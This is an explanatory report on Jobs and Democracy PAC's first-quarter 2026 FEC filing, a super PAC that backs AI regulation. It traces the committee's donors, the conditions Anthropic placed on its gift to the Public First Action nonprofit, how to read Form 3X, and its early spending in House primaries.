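# Jobs and Democracy PAC's report to the Federal Election Commission for the first quarter of 2026: donors and early spending

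## What is Jobs and Democracy PAC, and what must its quarterly report disclose?

Jobs and Democracy PAC is a political committee that supports Democratic candidates for Congress who favor regulating artificial intelligence. It is a super PAC, so it may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with their campaigns. It must name its donors in periodic reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law. The report for the first quarter of 2026, due on April 15, covers January 1 to March 31, when the committee spent money on House primaries in North Carolina, Texas and New York. Much of the interest in the report concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because it gave $20 million to the nonprofit at the head of the committee's network.

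### The Public First network

Two former House members, Brad Carson (Democrat of Oklahoma) and Chris Stewart (Republican of Utah), launched the network in late 2025. They first announced an organization called Public First and two super PACs, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New bipartisan super PAC network aims to put the brakes on AI*. A third super PAC followed, also named Public First, which makes the filings easy to misread.

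| Organization | Legal form | Candidates it supports | FEC number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Both parties | – |
| Public First PAC (registered as "Public First") | Super PAC | Both parties | C00930503 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | Democrats | C00928374 |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC | Republicans | C00928390 |

Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a tracker of political money. Jorge Badillo, the treasurer of Jobs and Democracy PAC, signs its filings. Citation Needed says Public First PAC registered on December 12, 2025. The FEC assigns committee numbers roughly in order, and Jobs and Democracy PAC's number is about 2,100 lower than Public First PAC's, so it probably registered somewhat earlier. Defending Our Values PAC's number is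 only sixteen higher than Jobs and Democracy PAC's, which fits a joint launch of the two.

The network's stated purpose is to "encourage AI transparency and safeguards", according to its launch press release, which the blogger danieleth quoted in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. In the same release, Carson spoke of "guarding against risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity". According to the Wikipedia article *Public First Action*, the nonprofit wants export controls on advanced AI chips and opposes federal preemption, meaning a national law that would override state AI laws. In February 2026 it announced plans to support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties in state and federal races. Jobs and Democracy PAC handles the Democratic side of the federal races. Citation Needed notes that some critics suspect the policies the network supports would mainly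 benefit Anthropic's business.

Carson and Stewart set up the network to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC that argues for light regulation and rapid development of AI. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with $100 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The two networks have much the same structure. Leading the Future has one affiliate for Democratic races (Think Big), another for Republican races (American Mission) and a nonprofit (Build American AI), according to the spending tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026).

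Leading the Future has had more money throughout. By mid-April 2026, it and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in donations, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. At the end of June, Public First Action put its own total at more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The smaller side might not need to match the larger one. danieleth argued at the launch that a fight between two big super PACs would draw voters' attention to AI, that politicians would then listen more to voters than to donors on the subject, and that voters want regulation.

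### Why the nonprofit's donors stay out of the report

The committee and the nonprofit share leaders and aims but follow different disclosure rules. A super PAC exists to influence elections, and it must register with the FEC and identify its donors. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organization under the tax code. It may spend on elections if politics is not its main activity, and federal election law generally does not require it to disclose its donors.

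When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the 501(c)(4) as the donor. The FEC's form for receipts has space for the donor's name and address, the date and amount of the contribution, and an individual donor's employer and occupation. It has no space for the people who funded a donor organization, so a super PAC can fill in every field correctly without disclosing who originally gave the money.

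The committee's filings for the second quarter of 2026 show $3.3 million from Public First PAC and nearly $10 million from Public First Action, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First PAC files its own report, which lists the names, employers and gifts of its individual donors. The larger sum can be traced only as far as Public First Action, a nonprofit. Anthropic disclosed its own gift to the nonprofit, and in April Axios described the company as the group's only disclosed donor.

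The nonprofit also spends on politics separately from the committee, and that spending does not belong in the committee's report. It has run advertisements, including one that praised Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee for her work on child safety online. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, citing Punchbowl News, reports that the nonprofit also gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, an outside super PAC active in a San Francisco House race. The donation became public in May 2026.

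### How to read Form 3X

Super PACs report on FEC Form 3X. The second-quarter *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) from Public First, the committee's sister organization, is a convenient example because it is only thirteen pages long. Its summary page works like a bank statement.

| Line on the summary page | April 1 to June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cash at the start of the period (6b) | $445,842.48 |
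| Total receipts (6c) | $3,410,150.00 |
| Total disbursements (7) | $3,362,442.42 |
| Cash at the close of the period (8) | $493,550.06 |

Closing cash equals opening cash plus receipts minus disbursements. Each line has two columns, one for the reporting period and one for the calendar year to date. The two should match in a first-quarter report that starts on January 1, so the distinction matters mainly in later reports.

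The next pages split the totals by type. Line 11 covers contributions, with 11(a) for those from individuals and organizations that are not political committees, 11(b) for those from parties, and 11(c) for those from other political committees. Line 21(b) covers running costs, line 23 covers gifts to other committees, and line 24 covers independent expenditures, which are payments that urge a vote for or against a candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign. Public First PAC, which Citation Needed calls the network's lead super PAC, reported nothing on line 24 for the first half of 2026. In those six months it collected money for the network's other PACs, and $4.34 million of the $4.42 million it paid out went to other political committees.

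After the totals, the schedules list individual transactions. Schedule A covers receipts. Every donor who has given more than $200 in the year gets an entry, and smaller gifts appear only as a lump sum ($250 in Public First PAC's second quarter). One entry lists a $1,000,000 gift on May 4 from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic PBC. The employer field shows only where a donor works, and a gift from Anthropic itself would appear under the company's name.

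Schedule B lists payments other than independent expenditures, with the payee, date and purpose of each. Public First PAC's entries include legal fees, accounting, card processing and four gifts to Jobs and Democracy PAC between May 22 and June 12. A gift from one committee to another should appear on both the giver's Schedule B and the recipient's Schedule A, so readers can check one filing against the other.

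Schedule E covers independent expenditures. Each entry gives the payee, the amount, the purpose, the candidate, whether the money supported or opposed that candidate, and a running total for the race. Committees use the same schedule for the short notices they file within a day or two of spending. One such notice, Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), lists two payments dated April 22 to the firm Bryson Gillette, $18,000 for producing an ad and $57,720 for placing digital ads. Both supported Brian Poindexter, a House candidate in Ohio. The notice doesn't list donors because Schedule E has no field for them.

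### Why contributions and total receipts can differ

Total receipts include some money that is not a donation. The most common example is an offset, such as a vendor's refund to a committee, which the committee enters on line 15 as a receipt. The refund adds nothing to what donors gave, but it raises total receipts and can put an advertising firm on Schedule A among the donors. This matters for the first quarter because the PAC reported about $1 million of spending against Jesse Jackson Jr. in an Illinois House primary and then, on March 7, amended every item to zero, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

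Jobs and Democracy PAC explained how it reports a refunded ad buy in a letter of August 5, 2026, *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)*. An FEC analyst had asked about its report for April 1 to June 3. Bryson Gillette had refunded the full price of a digital ad buy, and the committee had amended its 24-hour notice to show an amount of zero. The FEC's filing software left the original amount on Schedule E, so the committee entered the refund on line 15 to offset it. The net amount is correct, but the report's totals for independent expenditures and receipts are both too high, because the first includes the canceled ad buy and the second includes the refund.

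The letter also describes an error in the other direction. The committee had received production work for an ad supporting Bob Brooks, a House candidate in Pennsylvania, as an in-kind contribution. According to Badillo, the software put the contribution on line 11(c) and the matching expense on line 21(b), so the expense was missing from Schedule E. If the committee's account is right, Schedule E can differ from the sum of the short notices without anyone having hidden anything.

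Line 17, "other federal receipts", is a less obvious reason that contributions and total receipts can differ. Public First PAC reported $3,910,450 in contributions and $4,910,450 in total receipts for the first half of 2026. The $1 million difference is on line 17, for which the form gives dividends and interest as examples. The committee began the year with no cash, so it did not earn $1 million in interest. Citation Needed lists a $1 million payment from Public First Action on February 24, which is very likely the same money. Here the contributions figure is the misleading one, because it leaves out what the nonprofit paid in.

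### What voters could see before March 3

North Carolina and Texas both held their primaries on March 3, 2026, and the same federal deadlines applied in both states.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 11 | Books close for the pre-primary report; last day of the 48-hour rule |
| February 12 to March 1 | 24-hour rule for independent expenditures |
| February 17 | The committee's first reported spending |
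| February 19 | Pre-primary report due |
| March 3 | Primaries in North Carolina and Texas |
| March 31 | End of the first quarter |
| April 15 | Quarterly report due |

The committee had to disclose its spending on races within days. Up to the twentieth day before an election, a committee that has spent $10,000 or more on a race must file a notice within 48 hours. After that, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. The FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods* lists February 12 as the start of the 24-hour period for the March 3 primaries, so that rule covered all the committee's spending in both states. New York votes in June, so the 48-hour rule applied there throughout the first quarter. The committee has not always met these deadlines. In the August letter, it acknowledged the FEC's concern about late 48-hour notices in the spring and promised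 new procedures.

A pre-primary report could also have disclosed donors before the vote. The FEC's *Congressional pre-election reporting dates (2026)* lists February 11 as the close of books and February 19 as the due date for both states. But under the FEC's *Primary election report notice* for Texas, a super PAC that files quarterly owes this report only if it has made previously undisclosed contributions or expenditures in connection with that election by the close of books. The committee's first reported spending came six days after the books closed, so it owed no pre-primary report. It did not file one voluntarily either, since its April report begins on January 1, and under the same notice a pre-primary filer's April report begins on February 12.

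Its donors therefore stayed undisclosed until mid-April, 43 days after the primaries. Starting the advertising earlier might not have revealed much more about them. Most of the network's large early gifts for which Citation Needed gives dates arrived between February 17 and 24, too late for a report covering activity through February 11. The only earlier gift it lists is $50,000 from the nonprofit in December 2025.

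The same thing happened several times that spring. Ohio's books closed on April 15, and the committee began spending on Poindexter a week later. Pennsylvania's books closed on April 29, and spending for Brooks began in mid-May. For the Texas runoff, the books closed on May 6, and spending for Colin Allred, a former representative, began about May 15. The exception was New York, where the committee had been buying ads for Alex Bores, a Democratic House candidate, for months before the books closed on June 3. It filed a pre-primary report there, due twelve days before the vote. The pattern need not be deliberate. Books close twenty days before an election, and a group that advertises only in the last two or three weeks will usually start spending after the books close.

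## Who gave the money reported for the first quarter?

Four donors gave Jobs and Democracy PAC $3,565,000 in the first quarter of 2026, not counting any gifts too small to itemize. Public First Action, the nonprofit at the head of the network, gave 74 percent of the money, and Public First PAC gave 21 percent. The other 5 percent came from two individuals: Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, and Girish Sastry, a self-employed researcher.

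These figures come from trackers that republish FEC data and from other committees' filings, not from the committee's own Form 3X. The most useful tracker page is *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) from Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI. The tracker pulls new filings from the FEC every six hours and automatically replaces originals with amended versions, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. If the committee has amended its April report, the current figures could differ slightly from those it first reported.

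| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | Public First Action | $650,000 |
| February 17 | Girish Sastry | $75,000 |
| February 23 | Jan Leike | $100,000 |
| February 23 or 24 | Public First Action | $1,500,000 |
| February 24 | Public First Action | $500,000 |
| On or before March 5 | Public First PAC | $740,000 |
| | Total | $3,565,000 |

The earliest of these gifts arrived on February 17, the day the committee's reported spending began. By February 24 the committee had received at least $2,825,000, or 79 percent of the quarter's donations. The last payment from Public First PAC came two days after North Carolina and Texas voted.

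### The nonprofit's $2.65 million

Transformer lists the nonprofit twice, as "Public First Action" with $2.65 million and as "Public First Action Inc" with $12.75 million. These are almost certainly the same donor. The $2.65 million row is the first-quarter figure, since it links to a single FEC report and equals the nonprofit's gifts through March 31. The other row covers later gifts. Together, the two rows show that the nonprofit gave $15.4 million for the year through September 30.

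The split into three gifts is an inference. Citation Needed gives dates for the nonprofit's payments to the network but doesn't show which super PAC received each one. Apart from the $1 million that went to Public First PAC, it lists five payments in the first quarter:

- $650,000 and $350,000 on February 17
- $1.5 million on February 23
- $1.5 million and $500,000 on February 24

Only the $650,000, the $500,000 and one of the two $1.5 million payments add up to $2.65 million, so the remaining $1.85 million must have gone to Defending Our Values PAC, the Republican affiliate. All five payments plus the $1 million for Public First PAC come to $5.5 million. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, published a week after the first-quarter filings, gives the same total for what the nonprofit had sent to the three super PACs.

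The nonprofit's share of the committee's donations changed little, from 74 percent in the first quarter to 78 percent for the nine months through September. The share from individuals fell from 4.9 percent to 1.2 percent.

### Checking the $740,000 from Public First PAC

The transfer from Public First PAC is the easiest receipt to check because that PAC also files its own reports. In April, Axios reported that Public First PAC had transferred $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $300,000 to its Republican counterpart, for a total of $1,040,000.

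Public First PAC's July report gives the same total by subtraction. Public First reported $4,340,000 in gifts to other committees for the year to date and $3,300,000 for the second quarter alone, which leaves $1,040,000 for the first. The second-quarter gifts all went to Jobs and Democracy PAC, in four payments:

| Date | Amount |
|---|---|
| May 22 | $750,000 |
| May 26 | $150,000 |
| June 3 | $400,000 |
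| June 12 | $2,000,000 |

The rest of Public First PAC's first-quarter accounts also balance. It started the year with no money and took in $1,500,300, almost all of it from the nonprofit and from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley. After $1,040,000 in transfers and $14,457.52 in running costs, it should have had $445,842.48 left. Its July report lists exactly that amount as the opening balance, which rules out another transfer in the first quarter.

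The two affiliates' own filings can show how they divided the $1,040,000. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists $300,000 from Public First PAC, received on February 11, which leaves $740,000 for Jobs and Democracy PAC. Adding the $3.3 million from the second quarter makes $4.04 million, which closely matches the $4.05 million that Transformer says Jobs and Democracy PAC received from Public First PAC through September. The difference of about $10,000 is probably a small later contribution.

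### The individual donors

Six individuals appear among the committee's donors for the year through September. Only Leike and Sastry clearly belong to the first quarter.

| Donor | Employer as filed | Amount | When | Known ties to Anthropic or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $100,000 | February 23 | Anthropic employee; formerly at OpenAI |
| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 | February 17 | Formerly at OpenAI |
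| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $50,000 | After March | Anthropic employee in other filings; formerly at OpenAI |
| Steven Adler | Clear-Eyed AI | $10,000 | After March | Formerly at OpenAI |
| Avi Green | Green Mountain Strategies Inc | $1,000 | After March | None known |
| Matthew Fisher | Adobe | $1,000 | Probably after March | None known |

Leike headed Anthropic's Alignment Science team when he gave, and did so until May 2026. He had earlier done alignment research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Leike also gave $100,000 to Defending Our Values PAC on the same day, so he supported the network's Democratic and Republican sides equally. In June he gave $400,000 to Public First PAC, which brought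 his total for the three super PACs to $600,000.

Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page on donations by the company and its staff, lists only one gift to the committee from an Anthropic employee, his $100,000. That gift made up 2.8 percent of the committee's first-quarter donations.

Sastry's entry gives his occupation as "independent research and advising". It doesn't mention OpenAI because the form requires only a donor's current employer. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's plan to restructure, which they opposed. They included Sastry, Adler and Markov, who are three of the committee's six individual donors. Leike also used to work at OpenAI.

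Filings disagree about Markov's employer. Transformer lists two $50,000 gifts from him, one to each of the network's partisan super PACs, and in both he is listed as a research scientist at Meta. But Transformer also has filings from the same election cycle that describe him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic. One of them records $7,000 for the campaign of Valerie Foushee, the North Carolina representative whom the committee supported. A search of the committee's donors for "Anthropic" will therefore miss him. He may have changed jobs between gifts, or one set of filings may be wrong. Transformer warns that filers occasionally give the wrong employer.

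#### Why the smaller gifts belong to later reports

The best evidence on timing is a count. Transformer wrote that six individuals had given directly to the network's three super PACs in the first-quarter filings. Six people have gifts that fit:

- Leike, who gave to both partisan super PACs
- Sastry, who gave to Jobs and Democracy PAC
- Cohen, who gave $500,000 to Public First PAC
- Peter Lofgren of Anthropic, who gave $5,000 to Defending Our Values PAC
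- Donovan Liam, a self-employed trader, who gave $5,000 to Defending Our Values PAC
- Fisher, who gave $1,000 to Defending Our Values PAC

So none of the money reported for the first quarter came from Markov, Adler or Green. Markov gave to Defending Our Values PAC on May 13, and he probably gave the same amount to Jobs and Democracy PAC around that time.

The count doesn't show whether Fisher gave to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the first quarter. He was already one of the six because of his March 31 gift to the Republican affiliate, so a gift to Jobs and Democracy PAC on the same day wouldn't have changed the number. The committee's itemized receipts through March 31 don't include him, so he more likely gave later. If he did give in the first quarter, his $1,000 would add 0.03 percent to the total.

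### Receipts that were not first-quarter donations

Bryson Gillette, the firm that places the committee's ads, is also listed among its sources of money, with $979,408 through March 31. If the firm is counted as a donor, it ranks second, ahead of Public First PAC, and the quarter's total is $4,544,408.

The money is almost certainly a refund, probably for the canceled ads in Illinois. The committee was the firm's customer, and Jobs and Democracy PAC's August letter to the FEC describes a similar refund from the same firm in the spring.

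The committee's total for the year fits this reading. Transformer reports that the committee raised $20.74 million through September, but the donors it lists, which don't include Bryson Gillette, add up to about $19.70 million. The $979,408 accounts for all but about $60,000 of the $1.04 million gap, and the spring refund probably accounts for the rest. The letter doesn't give the price of the refunded ads, but the digital ads the committee bought for Brian Poindexter in April cost $57,720, which is close to the remaining amount. Since the two refunds fill the gap almost completely, the list is unlikely to be missing a large donor.

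Stronger Together PA, a super PAC that supported Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, did contribute the $13,500, but after the first quarter. The amount is very likely the value of in-kind production work for a Brooks ad, which Jobs and Democracy PAC received between April 1 and June 3. The committee's letter doesn't name the donor, but Stronger Together PA is the only political committee from outside the network on Transformer's donor list.

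Citation Needed says the committee has raised $2.9 million. That total seems to combine the nonprofit's first-quarter money with outside gifts from both quarters, and to leave out the millions that the nonprofit gave after March. Without the $740,000 from Public First PAC, first-quarter donations come to $2,825,000, which would round to $2.8 million. Adding the later gifts from Markov, Adler, Green and Stronger Together PA brings the sum to $2,899,500.

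## How much of the money can be traced to Anthropic?

The only visible link between Anthropic and the committee's first-quarter donations is $100,000 from Jan Leike, an Anthropic employee. Most of the committee's money came from the nonprofit, which doesn't name its donors. Anthropic itself gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, on condition that none of it went toward influencing federal elections.

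| Money | Reached the committee in the first quarter | Share of its donations |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from Anthropic staff | $100,000 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic's $20 million gift to the nonprofit | None, if the nonprofit kept to the condition | 0% |
| The nonprofit's other donors | $3.19 million to $3.39 million, on the same assumption | 89% to 95% |

Press reports often treat all of this as Anthropic's money. On the day the company announced its gift, Bloomberg's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) also described the gift as money for candidates. A week later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) called the committee "backed by Anthropic PBC". These readings were reasonable at the time, because nobody had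 publicly mentioned a condition.

Fortune (2026) had less excuse for imprecision when it wrote in late June, more than two months after the condition became public, that two AI companies had spent $27 million on the New York race. The claim was imprecise about OpenAI as well as Anthropic, since OpenAI's president gives to Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Citation Needed likewise describes the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic".

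### The condition on Anthropic's gift

Anthropic did not mention a condition in its announcement of February 12, 2026. The company said the nonprofit would "support public education about AI" and promote safeguards. It also said that vast resources had gone to political organizations on the other side, and that the nonprofit was "working to fill that gap". A reader could easily have taken that to mean spending on elections.

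The condition became public in mid-April, in Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. "Anthropic restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections," a company spokesperson said. According to Transformer, Anthropic disclosed this only after a reporter asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

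That ban is a likely reason for the condition. The Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*, which was published before the gift. Federal law bars contractors, but not their employees, from contributing to parties, political committees or federal candidates, so a direct gift from Anthropic to the committee would probably have been illegal. Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen told the Examiner that earmarking a gift to a 501(c)(4) for a super PAC would also break the law, but that the FEC rarely enforces the ban.

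The network gives the same account of the gift. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) cites a spokesman who said the money was for educating the public on AI policy and not for political purposes. Outsiders can't verify this account, because the super PACs' filings don't show what conditions donors attached to gifts to the nonprofit.

The condition leaves some room for ads about politicians. Transformer describes an ad in which the nonprofit said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Since the ad didn't tell viewers how to vote, the tax authorities wouldn't necessarily count it as political activity. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's money paid for it.

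Anthropic gave the nonprofit another $20 million in July, too late for the April report. According to Anthropic's statement of July 21, 2026, the nonprofit can't use either gift to influence a candidate's race at any level of government. A spokesperson repeated this in Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). In April the company had mentioned only federal elections, but the broader wording makes no difference to the committee, which works only on federal races.

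### Did the gift free other money for elections?

Money is interchangeable, so the condition doesn't settle whether Anthropic's gift helped the committee. Suppose the nonprofit had planned to spend $20 million from other donors on policy work. Anthropic's gift could pay for that work instead, leaving the other donors' $20 million available for super PACs.

The nonprofit probably didn't need that help in the first quarter. In April, Carson told Axios that it had more than $50 million in cash. Even if that figure included all of Anthropic's gift and the three super PACs' cash, which totaled less than $3 million, at least $27 million must have come from other donors. That is about five times the $5.5 million the nonprofit had sent to the super PACs by the end of March.

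Carson's figure doesn't come from a public filing, and other donors may also have attached conditions. The nonprofit's spokesperson didn't answer when Transformer asked what portion of the group's contributions could go to election spending.

The objection is stronger under tax law. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a 501(c)(4) must spend less than half of its money on politics, so each dollar it spends on public education lets it spend almost another dollar on politics. If the nonprofit spent Anthropic's first $20 million on education and did no other nonpolitical work, it could still spend almost $20 million on elections.

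This matters more for the rest of the year than for the first quarter. Transformer's tracker pages show that the nonprofit had given the three super PACs about $24 million by the end of September. To keep political spending below half of its total, it would need more than $24 million of nonpolitical spending, and Anthropic's two gifts could cover all of that. The nonprofit may have had enough nonpolitical spending without those gifts, but its tax return for 2026 isn't due until next year.

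The spokesman's statement to CNBC is the closest the network has come to a reply. It addresses the charge that the nonprofit passed Anthropic's money to campaigns, but not the argument that the gift freed up other money.

Anthropic's gift may also have helped the network's reputation. Transformer argued that the belief that Anthropic was funding the super PACs made them look like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future and may have attracted other donors. It added that the network might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for elections. That judgment now looks wrong, since the committee alone had reported $18.5 million in independent expenditures by December.

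### How much came from the nonprofit

The nonprofit gave the committee $2,650,000 directly. It also supplied some of the $740,000 that came from Public First PAC. Public First PAC started the year with no cash. It then took in $1,000,000, almost certainly from the nonprofit, and $500,300 from individuals, nearly all of it from Michael Cohen.

The nonprofit supplied at least $239,700 of the $740,000 that Public First PAC sent the committee, and possibly all of it. The minimum assumes that Public First PAC passed on all $500,300 it received from individuals.

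The dates narrow this range. Defending Our Values PAC received $300,000 from Public First PAC on February 11, but Citation Needed dates the nonprofit's $1,000,000 to February 24, so the $300,000 must have come from individuals, almost certainly from Cohen. That left at most $200,300 of individuals' money for the committee, so at least $539,700 of the $740,000 came from the nonprofit.

| Nonprofit's money | Minimum from amounts alone | Minimum using dates | Maximum |
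|---|---|---|---|
| Through Public First PAC | $239,700 | $539,700 | $740,000 |
| Directly | $2,650,000 | $2,650,000 | $2,650,000 |
| Total | $2,889,700 | $3,189,700 | $3,390,000 |
| Share of the committee's $3,565,000 | 81% | 89% | 95% |

If either date is wrong, the minimum goes back to 81 percent.

Little is known about who gave this money to the nonprofit. Carson told CNBC that its donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. Anthropic employees could also be among them, because the contractor ban doesn't apply to staff and the company's condition covers only its own gifts. Anthropic's staff therefore contributed at least Leike's $100,000 to the committee's first-quarter receipts.

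### Later gifts from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic employees gave far more in the second quarter, mostly through Public First PAC. Six of them gave that PAC $3,154,900, more than 92 percent of its receipts for the quarter.

| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | May 4 | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | June 8 | $999,900 |
| Jan Leike | June 8 | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | June 10 | $250,000 |
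| Shauna Kravec | June 11 | $500,000 |
| Adam Jermyn | June 22 | $5,000 |

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) noted that Amodei gave his own money and that Public First PAC could use it in elections.

Most of the staff's money went on to the committee. Public First PAC sent it $3.3 million that quarter and had only about $701,000 from other sources, made up of $445,842 left over from March and $255,250 in new gifts. So at least $2.6 million of the $3.3 million came from Anthropic employees. Leike's direct gift brings the total to at least $2.7 million, or about 14 percent of all donations to the committee through September.

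Anthropic employees also supported the committee's candidates through other donations. According to Transformer, they gave $790,000 to DREAM NYC, a separate super PAC with close ties to Bores's campaign, $263,000 to the campaign itself, and $17,500 to Valerie Foushee's campaign.

### Should the network name its donors?

In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Transformer argued that the nonprofit should name its donors. The nonprofit lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but it had sent at least $5.5 million to super PACs without disclosing who gave the money. Transformer reasoned that all of that money came from people or organizations other than Anthropic, because Anthropic's gift wasn't available for elections.

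Transformer accepted that a nonprofit has less need to disclose its funding if it only does public education. It objected to using a nonprofit to fund super PACs, which must otherwise tell voters who pays for their ads. It said Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) doing this at the time, though the practice is common in Washington.

The nonprofit declined to discuss its donors, as a matter of general policy. Cohen, who gave under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". The arrangement is standard, but that doesn't explain why voters shouldn't know who the donors are. Transformer acknowledged that disclosure by AI developers helps the public judge dangerous systems, while disclosure by political donors helps prevent corruption. A group could care more about disclosure by AI developers without being inconsistent.

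Fear of trouble at work would be a better argument for keeping donors anonymous, since an OpenAI employee who gives to the nonprofit is helping to fund the opponents of a super PAC backed by OpenAI's president. But some employees of rival companies have given openly. Public First's July report lists Dillon Bowen of OpenAI, who gave $5,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind, who gave $250,000.

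Leading the Future's donations are much easier to trace than the committee's, for which filings identify the original donors of at most 11 percent. The only donation in Leading the Future's first-quarter report is $25 million given on February 11 by A16Z Capital Management, a company belonging to Andreessen Horowitz. Its only other receipts were $225,222 in bank interest. The report attributes half of the donation to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders, so voters could see who had given all of the group's donations that quarter. The $25 million was seven times what the committee received in donations.

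Leading the Future's disclosure has gaps too. It funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that, according to Transformer, almost certainly has undisclosed donors but isn't Leading the Future's main tool for influencing elections. Perplexity, an AI company and government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate entity, Perplex AI.

The Campaign Legal Center, a group that works for stricter campaign finance rules, has criticized AI money on both sides. Its report *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger disclosure rules and counts Anthropic among donors making "an open effort to elect candidates", which doesn't fit the condition on the company's gifts. In May the group filed an FEC complaint against Leading the Future's two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules,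 CLC Alleges* (2026) alleges that the affiliates used shell companies to hide which vendors they were paying. The complaint does not concern the affiliates' donors.

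## What did the committee spend the money on?

In the first quarter of 2026 the committee spent about $2.23 million on ads for three Democratic House candidates. It spent 72 percent of this on ads for Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who won her primary by less than one percentage point. The rest went to ads for Alex Bores in New York, who lost in June, and Colin Allred in Texas, who advanced to a runoff. The committee also paid its ad firm almost $1 million, which the firm returned on March 31.

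These figures come from the committee's 24-hour and 48-hour notices, as listed in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

| Date | Foushee (NC-04) | Bores (NY-12) | Allred (TX-33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | – | $137,760 | – |
| February 19 | $270,880 | – | – |
| February 20 | $337,778 | – | – |
| February 23 | $1,004,000 | $141,525 | – |
| February 25 | – | – | $149,926 |
| February 27 | – | $188,700 | – |
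| Total | $1,612,658 | $467,985 | $149,926 |

All of these purchases date from February, and 79 percent of the money went to the two races that voted on March 3.

The committee's largest purchase was $1 million of ads for Foushee on February 23. Before a nonprofit gave it $1.5 million on February 23 or 24, the committee had raised $825,000 and had already bought $746,418 of ads, so it could not have paid for the $1 million purchase without that gift. Most of the Foushee campaign therefore depended on money from donors whom voters can't identify.

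### North Carolina: Foushee against Allam

Foushee, a two-term incumbent, faced Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner whom she had also beaten in the 2022 primary. In December 2025 Foushee became one of three co-chairs of the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which helps shape the party's policy on AI regulation. That appointment is the most likely reason the committee took an interest in her.

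AI was already an issue in the district because of a large data center proposed near the town of Apex. David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that hundreds of residents had signed an open letter asking the candidates to oppose the project and reject super PAC money from the industry. Allam supported a national moratorium on new data centers and called the rise in electricity prices near them "an AI tax on our power". Foushee opposed a ban. She said in *The Road to Victory in NC-04 Runs Through Western Wake County* (Pellegrini de Paur and Bohl, 2026) that she wanted to hold data centers and technology companies accountable for their energy use, land use and environmental effects.

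#### How the late money changed the race

Before the committee began spending, outside groups had spent much more on Allam than on Foushee. American Priorities, a super PAC that opposes pro-Israel lobbying money, had spent $550,000 to support Allam, and other progressive groups had added nearly $500,000, according to Dayen. Within about a week, Foushee had the advantage. A few days before the vote, The Downballot's *Morning Digest*, an elections newsletter, counted nearly $2.4 million in outside spending for Foushee and $1.3 million for Allam.

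Allam's side then narrowed the gap in outside spending. On March 2, *Last-minute money boosts Allam in NC-04 Dem primary, but Foushee holds edge* (Leslie and Kingdollar, 2026) put the total at $4,468,582, a record for a primary in the state. It attributed 53 percent (about $2.37 million) to Foushee's supporters and 47 percent (about $2.10 million) to Allam's. Only $278,500 of the outside money backing Allam had arrived over the preceding weekend, so The Downballot must have counted her earlier support differently.

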